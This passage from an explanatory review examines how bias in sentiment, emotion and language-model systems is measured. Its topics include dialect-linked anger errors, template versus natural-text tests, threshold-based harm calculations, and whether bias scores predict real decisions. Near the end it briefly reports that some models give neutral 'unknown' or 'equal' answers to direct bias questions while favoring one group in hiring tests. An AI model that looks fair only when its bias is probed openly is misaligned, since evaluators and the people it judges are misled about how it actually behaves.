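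VADER shows how much results on this test can differ from those on a template test. It assigns no sentiment to "he" or "she", so it gives "He feels angry" and "She feels angry" the same score, but it was one of the tools that made significantly more errors on men's posts.

### African American English

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tests emotion systems on tweets from Los Angeles. The researchers scored each tweet by how many features of African American English it contained, such as "be" for a habitual action or the missing "is" in "She a nurse". They then collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, about half of which had many such features. Only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided the labels for that half.

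SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. These rates are high partly because the researchers used a low threshold, counting an emotion as present at any score of 0.05 or more. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger less often, but it did so 2.8 times as often in tweets with many features as in those with few. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in tweets with many features.

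These results need careful interpretation because the two sets of tweets differ in more than grammar. Two of the dialect features involve words that many people consider profane, and these features are among those most strongly linked to the systems' labels. The dialect speakers gave such words less weight than the other annotators did, so the systems may be misreading friendly swearing as anger. The human labels are also limited, since only three annotators were fluent in the dialect and about a quarter of the tweets with many dialect features had only one label.

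Dorn and colleagues also found that the systems predicted more anger in neighborhoods with more African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because, without correct labels for all those tweets, the correlation could reflect errors or real differences in what people wrote.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier shows that a skewed training set can cause such errors, but removing the skew may not be enough to prevent them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using the emojis in the tweets as labels. When they gave both dialects the same share of happy tweets, the classifiers' accuracy on happy and sad tweets still differed between dialects by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points. This range includes classifiers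 trained with methods meant to reduce bias. The data set infers each tweeter's ethnicity from dialect, so the result is more directly about dialect than about race.

### Comparing results for sentiment and emotion

The two studies that tested the same systems on both templates and natural text looked at toxicity and pronouns. For sentiment and emotion, the closest comparisons mostly set template results from one study against natural-text results from another.

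| System and group | Templates | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on film reviews, gender | Male sentences 0.040 higher (Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi) | Male versions of reviews 0.0015 higher with a list of 17 word pairs (Jentzsch and Turan) |
| Google's sentiment tool, disability | Disability terms lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.04 (Venkit and colleagues) | Disability phrases lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.06 in Reddit sentences (Hutchinson and colleagues) |
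| Emotion systems, race and anger | 28 of 46 submissions scored African American names higher, 7 scored them lower (Kiritchenko and Mohammad) | False anger more than twice as common in tweets with many features of African American English (Dorn and colleagues) |
| VADER, gender | No difference between "he" and "she" | More errors on posts by men (Smirnov and colleagues) |

The BERT results agree in direction, but the difference on templates is more than twenty times the difference on reviews. It is still far larger without the pair "spinster" and "bachelor", perhaps because a sentence like "This girl is a pilot" contains so little other evidence of sentiment. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different reviews.

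Phrases for people with disabilities lowered scores by similar amounts in the template study and the study of naturally occurring text. Both results are open to the same main doubt, because phrases for people without disabilities also lowered the scores.

The agreement on race and anger is harder to interpret because the templates tested the names of people mentioned in a sentence, while the tweets tested the writer's dialect. A system could associate anger with both or with only one. The direction of the difference also varies across systems, since some later neural models gave African American names lower anger scores on the same EEC sentences.

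A better comparison would put the EEC's matched pairs, such as "my aunt" and "my uncle", into real sentences that mention one relative, then score these sentences and the original templates with the same system. If the score difference within pairs was smaller in the real sentences, the tester could check whether it shrank steadily as the sentences got longer or contained more emotional words. This would at least show how much a template result depends on the template's simplicity, though it wouldn't provide any information about writers.

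### Control, realism and cost

Swapping words in real text removes some of the realism that is the reason for using it. If a tester replaces only the first pronoun in "He forgot his keys", the result could be "Rihanna forgot his keys". Changing every gendered word avoids this mismatch, but it would turn a married couple in the film reviews into two husbands in one version and two wives in the other, changing the couple's sexual orientation as well as their gender.

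Real text also contains demographic clues that the tester did not change. Jentzsch and Turan note that names and topics can signal gender, and a review may still name an actress after her pronouns have been changed to "he". Eloundou and colleagues filtered out requests that implied a gender or race. This keeps such clues out of the comparison, but it also excludes some of the requests most likely to reveal the user's group to a chatbot.

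Testing how systems treat different writers requires expensive, sensitive data. Smirnov and colleagues had to license the TalkLife posts, and they published the systems' outputs but not the posts. To protect users' privacy, they ran every language model on their own computers, which ruled out large commercial models. OpenAI tested its models on private conversations, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same requests. Dorn and colleagues used public tweets, but these date from 2010 to 2014, and the cost of running GPT-4o mini limited the sample to 2,500. The EEC is free, exposes nobody's messages and takes minutes to run on a new system, so evidence from templates is easier to update than evidence from real writers.

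## Does a measured difference show harm?

A score difference harms someone through a decision only if the score is used to make the decision, the difference changes that decision, and the change leaves the person worse off. Scores can also harm people without any decision if others see them and they are demeaning. A template test measures only the score difference, so showing harm requires separate evidence that the other conditions hold.

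### From a score to a lost refund

Suppose a company's telephone staff write a short note about each complaint, such as "She is annoyed about the late delivery". Software scores each note for anger, and notes above 0.70 go to a senior team that can give refunds immediately. Notes about men score 0.03 higher than otherwise identical notes about women, which is about the size of the largest average gaps in the 2018 results.

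As with the label flips described earlier, the 0.03 matters only near the threshold, here for notes about women that score between 0.67 and 0.70. If $S$ is the score of a randomly chosen note about a woman, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\delta$ is the score difference, the share of women who lose out is

$$\Pr(\tau-\delta < S \le \tau)\approx \delta\, f(\tau),$$

where $f(\tau)$ measures how crowded the scores are near the threshold. It equals 1 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the result for 100,000 notes about women and 100,000 matching notes about men.

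| Scores of notes about women | Women escalated | Men escalated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 3,000 |
| Bell curve around 0.70, standard deviation 0.10 | 50,000 | 61,791 | 11,791 |
| Bell curve around 0.40, standard deviation 0.10 | 135 | 347 | 212 |

The same score difference affects 212 women in one case and more than fifty times as many in another. In the last row, few women lose out, but a man is 2.6 times as likely as a woman to reach the senior team. Both the count and the ratio are correct, but a company that published only one would mislead readers.

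With a fixed threshold, a man's refund does not affect whether a woman gets one. That changes if the senior team can handle only the 60,000 angriest of the 200,000 notes. If scores were evenly spread, the team would deal with 31,500 men and 28,500 women instead of 30,000 of each, so 1,500 women would lose their places to men.

As with toxicity scores, who is worse off depends on how the company uses the score. If it closed the accounts of customers who scored above 0.70, the men would be worse off.

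### Cases near the line

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern. In the study, 11 language models acting as police dispatchers read transcripts of invented emergency calls and chose one of five priority levels for each. The calls came in 15 pairs. Some pairs changed a man to a woman, while others added a detail such as Islamic dress or a suspect being Black. Across 19,800 answers, these changes affected the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, and the effect largely disappeared when the call plainly determined the priority.

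An unclear call is close to the line between two priority levels, so a small influence can change its level. The lack of clarity may also lead a model to rely more on the description of the person. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and its race and religion pairs share the weakness discussed earlier, since they compare a description with no description. As with the refunds, it's unclear which direction is harmful. A higher priority brings help to a caller sooner, but it can also send armed officers to a man who has done nothing.

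Differences in average scores can be poor predictors of who gets selected. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models score résumés and student essays, then simulated selecting the highest-scoring candidates. For essays, the average score gap between two groups correlated at 0.89 with the gap in their selection rates. For résumés, the correlation was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Some groups had almost the same average score as white men but quite different chances of selection. The résumé scores were skewed and had more extreme values, which probably explains the weaker correlation, since it is hard to tell from a group's average how many of its members score near the top.

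The researchers recommend a measure based on rank. It takes all pairs of candidates from two groups and calculates the share in which the model ranks the first group's candidate higher, minus the share in which it ranks the second's higher. This correlated with the selection gap at 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. The improvement is expected because the simulation also selected people by rank, but this match is the reason to use the measure. A tester who knows how a company will use a score can measure the difference at that point instead of averaging over the whole scale.

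### What kind of harm, and to whom?

Researchers often leave these steps out. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing, 15 of them on sentiment analysis, and sorted them by the harm that motivated them. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as with the refunds. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favorably than others, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many others named an immediate harm such as stereotyping, then justified their work by its imagined later effects, for instance on résumé screening.

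One of their examples is that papers use "racial bias" for three different findings: the unpleasant associations of African American names in word embeddings, the EEC's score differences between names, and toxicity classifiers' tendency to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Only the last finding directly concerns how a system treats Black writers, and none of the three shows what anyone lost. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did more than many of the reviewed papers do by describing a possible victim, the angry woman whose call has to wait. But they had no data on call centres and could not estimate how often that would happen.

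Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the invented company, the statement might be that women wait longer for refunds than equally angry men, which is unfair because the wait should depend on the complaint. Stating the harm this way shows three things that a template test does not measure: the score difference in real staff notes, the number of notes that score near 0.70 and the length of the wait.

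They also count representational harm as harm in its own right, even when no one loses a job or a refund, because language passes on beliefs about groups and helps to justify their unequal positions. On this view, a system that rates a Black woman's irritation as angrier than a white woman's causes harm by repeating the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype.

This argument is most convincing when people see the scores. A media-monitoring service that overstated the anger in articles about Black politicians would give its clients a false and demeaning picture, even if no client acted on it. The argument is weaker when a score only routes a call and is then discarded, because nobody sees it. One kind of harm can also lead to the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how skewed portrayals in training text can lead a model to encode assumptions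 about who is qualified or creditworthy, which may affect decisions about jobs and loans.

### Bias as something nobody can observe directly

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply an approach from the social sciences to such gaps. Researchers cannot observe socioeconomic status directly, so they infer it from facts such as income and education. Each choice involves an assumption that can cause harm if it is wrong. In their clearest example, American health systems used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, assuming that the sickest patients would cost the most. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong measure of need.

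A template test uses the score difference as a proxy for bias. Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measurement is reliable, which for the EEC includes whether the result holds when the templates are reworded. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects, which lead to the following questions about a template test.

| Aspect of validity | Question for a template test |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
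| Content | Do the swapped words and sentences cover what the tester means by bias? |
| Convergent | Do other good tests of the same bias agree? |
| Discriminant | Does the difference partly reflect something else, such as how rare a name is? |
| Predictive | Do systems with larger differences treat people more unequally in use? |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers already have reason to believe about bias? |
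| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the test? |

They treat validity as a matter of degree, so a test can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The last question applies even to a careful test, because a company whose system passes may call it "fair" and stop looking for problems.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, used this framework to audit 90 bias tests from 77 papers on language models that generate text. For 22% of the tests, they could not tell how an ideal model should behave. About a quarter of the tests looked for lower sentiment in text about marginalized groups, but the papers rarely examined whether lower sentiment does any harm. Text can be positive in sentiment and still show low regard for a group, as described earlier, and many stereotypes about food or dress are neither positive nor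 negative. The audit covered generated text rather than sentiment-scoring systems like those tested in 2018, but the EEC also leaves unexamined whether a difference in sentiment does harm.

### Do test scores predict behavior in use?

The ideal study would compare the EEC results of many sentiment systems with how each system affected the people it was used on. The closest available studies compare results from other bias tests with results on other tasks.

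The largest of them is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), in which Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues deliberately made word embeddings more or less biased and used them to train hundreds of systems. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. If the usual association test for embeddings predicted bias in use, systems built on more biased embeddings should have had more unequal errors. The researchers found no such relationship that held across tasks and languages. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with one type of embedding and absent with another.

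Part of the problem was a mismatch between the words in the two tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a bias score of zero could produce a gap of about 0.1 in F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between a model's internal bias and its bias on a task almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the internal measurement used a different data set from the task. A test therefore seems to predict bias best when it closely resembles the way the system will be used. The EEC has the advantage of testing the finished system, but few real texts resemble its sentences.

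Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, explain why a system's negative association with a group's name need not harm that group. They imagine a country where southerners often use "northern" as a negative word in reviews, but northerners never use it. A sentiment system learns that "northern" is negative. If a developer removes this association to help northerners, the system does no better on their reviews, which don't contain the word, and does worse on reviews by southerners, which often do.

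They then compared 13 language models. Template tests measured how strongly each model associated occupations with "he" or "she", and a separate test measured whether its guesses at missing words matched men's answers better than women's. Models with more biased associations did not consistently show larger gaps in how well their guesses matched men's and women's answers. With only 13 models and no published correlation sizes, the comparison can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also tested how well models serve different users, so it doesn't address the harm of portraying a group badly.

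Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a short artificial test would help a buyer choose a model. They used sentence fragments such as "accountant is" and pronoun puzzles to measure how strongly seven models linked gender to 40 occupations. They then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users and exercises for learners of English. Of the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on the writing tasks, and a model picked at random would be the least biased in about three. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a buyer could not have relied on a single realistic task instead.

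*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight newer models on Chilean surnames. When asked to divide 100 points among a person's possible schools or universities, seven of the eight gave significantly more points to prestigious ones if the surname suggested an elite family than if it was common. The gap reached 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same models then scored matched applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Surnames made almost no difference to most models' scores, and the strength of a model's association did not reliably predict how much surnames affected its decisions (*r* = 0.20, *p* = 0.63).

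Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but Gemini's results alone show that a model can have a strong association without showing it in its behavior. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that template benchmarks often fail to distinguish a model that has information about a bias from one that exhibits it. The gap between association and behavior matters less for the invented company, because its software escalates any score above 0.70. It is uncertain, though, whether the difference found in test sentences also occurs in staff notes.

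Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests found gender bias related to occupations. But the tests agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased, with a concordance of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The direction of bias also differed between tests. Models mostly favored women when forced to choose, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes in free writing. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, so the study could have missed some weak agreement. Adding six older or smaller models made several tests more reliable but did not make them agree, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

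### Reasons to act on a small difference

The same study also supports using quick tests, since most of them detected bias even though they could not rank the models. Direct proof of harm usually comes late. The invented company could prove the harm by letting women wait for refunds for a year and then comparing the waiting times. Running the EEC first takes minutes. If it shows a difference of 0.03, the developer can check how the system reacts to ordinary rewordings, test it on staff notes and count the notes near 0.70 before any customer is affected. In a real case, template tests exposed a problem that toxicity classifiers had with the word "gay", and developers changed the training data.

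Small differences can also add up. In the evenly spread case above, a man's chance of escalation is 33% and a woman's is 30%, a ratio of 1.1. If a complaint had to pass five filters with the same ratio, a man would be 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times as likely to get through. This assumes that every filter favors men. If companies used systems with opposite biases, as in many of the 2018 results for gender, the effects would partly cancel out. They would not if most companies bought the same system, or if most systems were biased in the same direction, as they were for race in 2018.

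These arguments justify further investigation, and sometimes a delay in releasing a system, but they don't make a score difference an estimate of harm. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), which measures how a model's stereotyped choices change with details such as place and audience, states that its score is not meant to predict harm in use.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the company runs a test and gets an average gender difference of 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The test may have been too small to detect a difference that matters. To check, the tester can use an equivalence test, which involves deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If the company's scores cluster around 0.70, a difference of 0.01 would affect about 4,000 of 100,000 women, so 0.01 might be a sensible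 limit. With the same estimate of 0.002, a 90% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.007 would rule out a difference that large, but one from −0.018 to 0.022 would not.

Abdullah X used this method for the Chilean surnames, with a limit of 0.10 standard deviations. Five of the eight models passed. Two others showed no significant preference, but their intervals were too wide to pass, so their results were inconclusive. The eighth, Llama 4 Maverick, significantly favored elite surnames (*p* = 0.04), but by only 0.095 standard deviations.

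Even a precise result applies only to the kind of case tested. The police dispatch models treated people much more equally in clear emergencies than in ambiguous ones, and most EEC sentences are clear because they name the emotion. A system that scores "My son feels furious" and "My daughter feels furious" equally might still treat sons and daughters differently in a note that only implies anger. The EEC also doesn't measure errors on texts written by different groups of people.

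Some models have learned to give neutral answers to obvious questions about bias. In the comparison of ten tests, the two that asked most directly about stereotypes found almost no bias, because the models usually answered "unknown" or "equal". Yet most of the same models favored women when a hiring test offered equally good candidates and no neutral option, which a buyer who used only the two direct tests would have missed.

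A difference can also exist inside a model without appearing in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status changed how several models internally represented the user's expertise, even where tests of the models' answers showed no disparity. When the researchers altered that representation directly, the answers changed, including in a hiring task. The hidden difference could therefore matter in situations the tests didn't cover, but it harms nobody unless it affects what a model writes or decides.

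Testing on realistic text doesn't remove the problem, because the signal of bias may be too weak to detect there. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies tests for bias in a model's internal representations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored 1.0 on counterfactual text but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

Finally, a system can cause harm even when the true difference between groups is zero. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out in their audit that people remember information that confirms what they already believe, so equally negative text can do more damage to a group that others already stereotype. And a company that cut off every caller with an anger score above 0.70 could treat men and women alike and still harm callers of both sexes who had good reason to complain.
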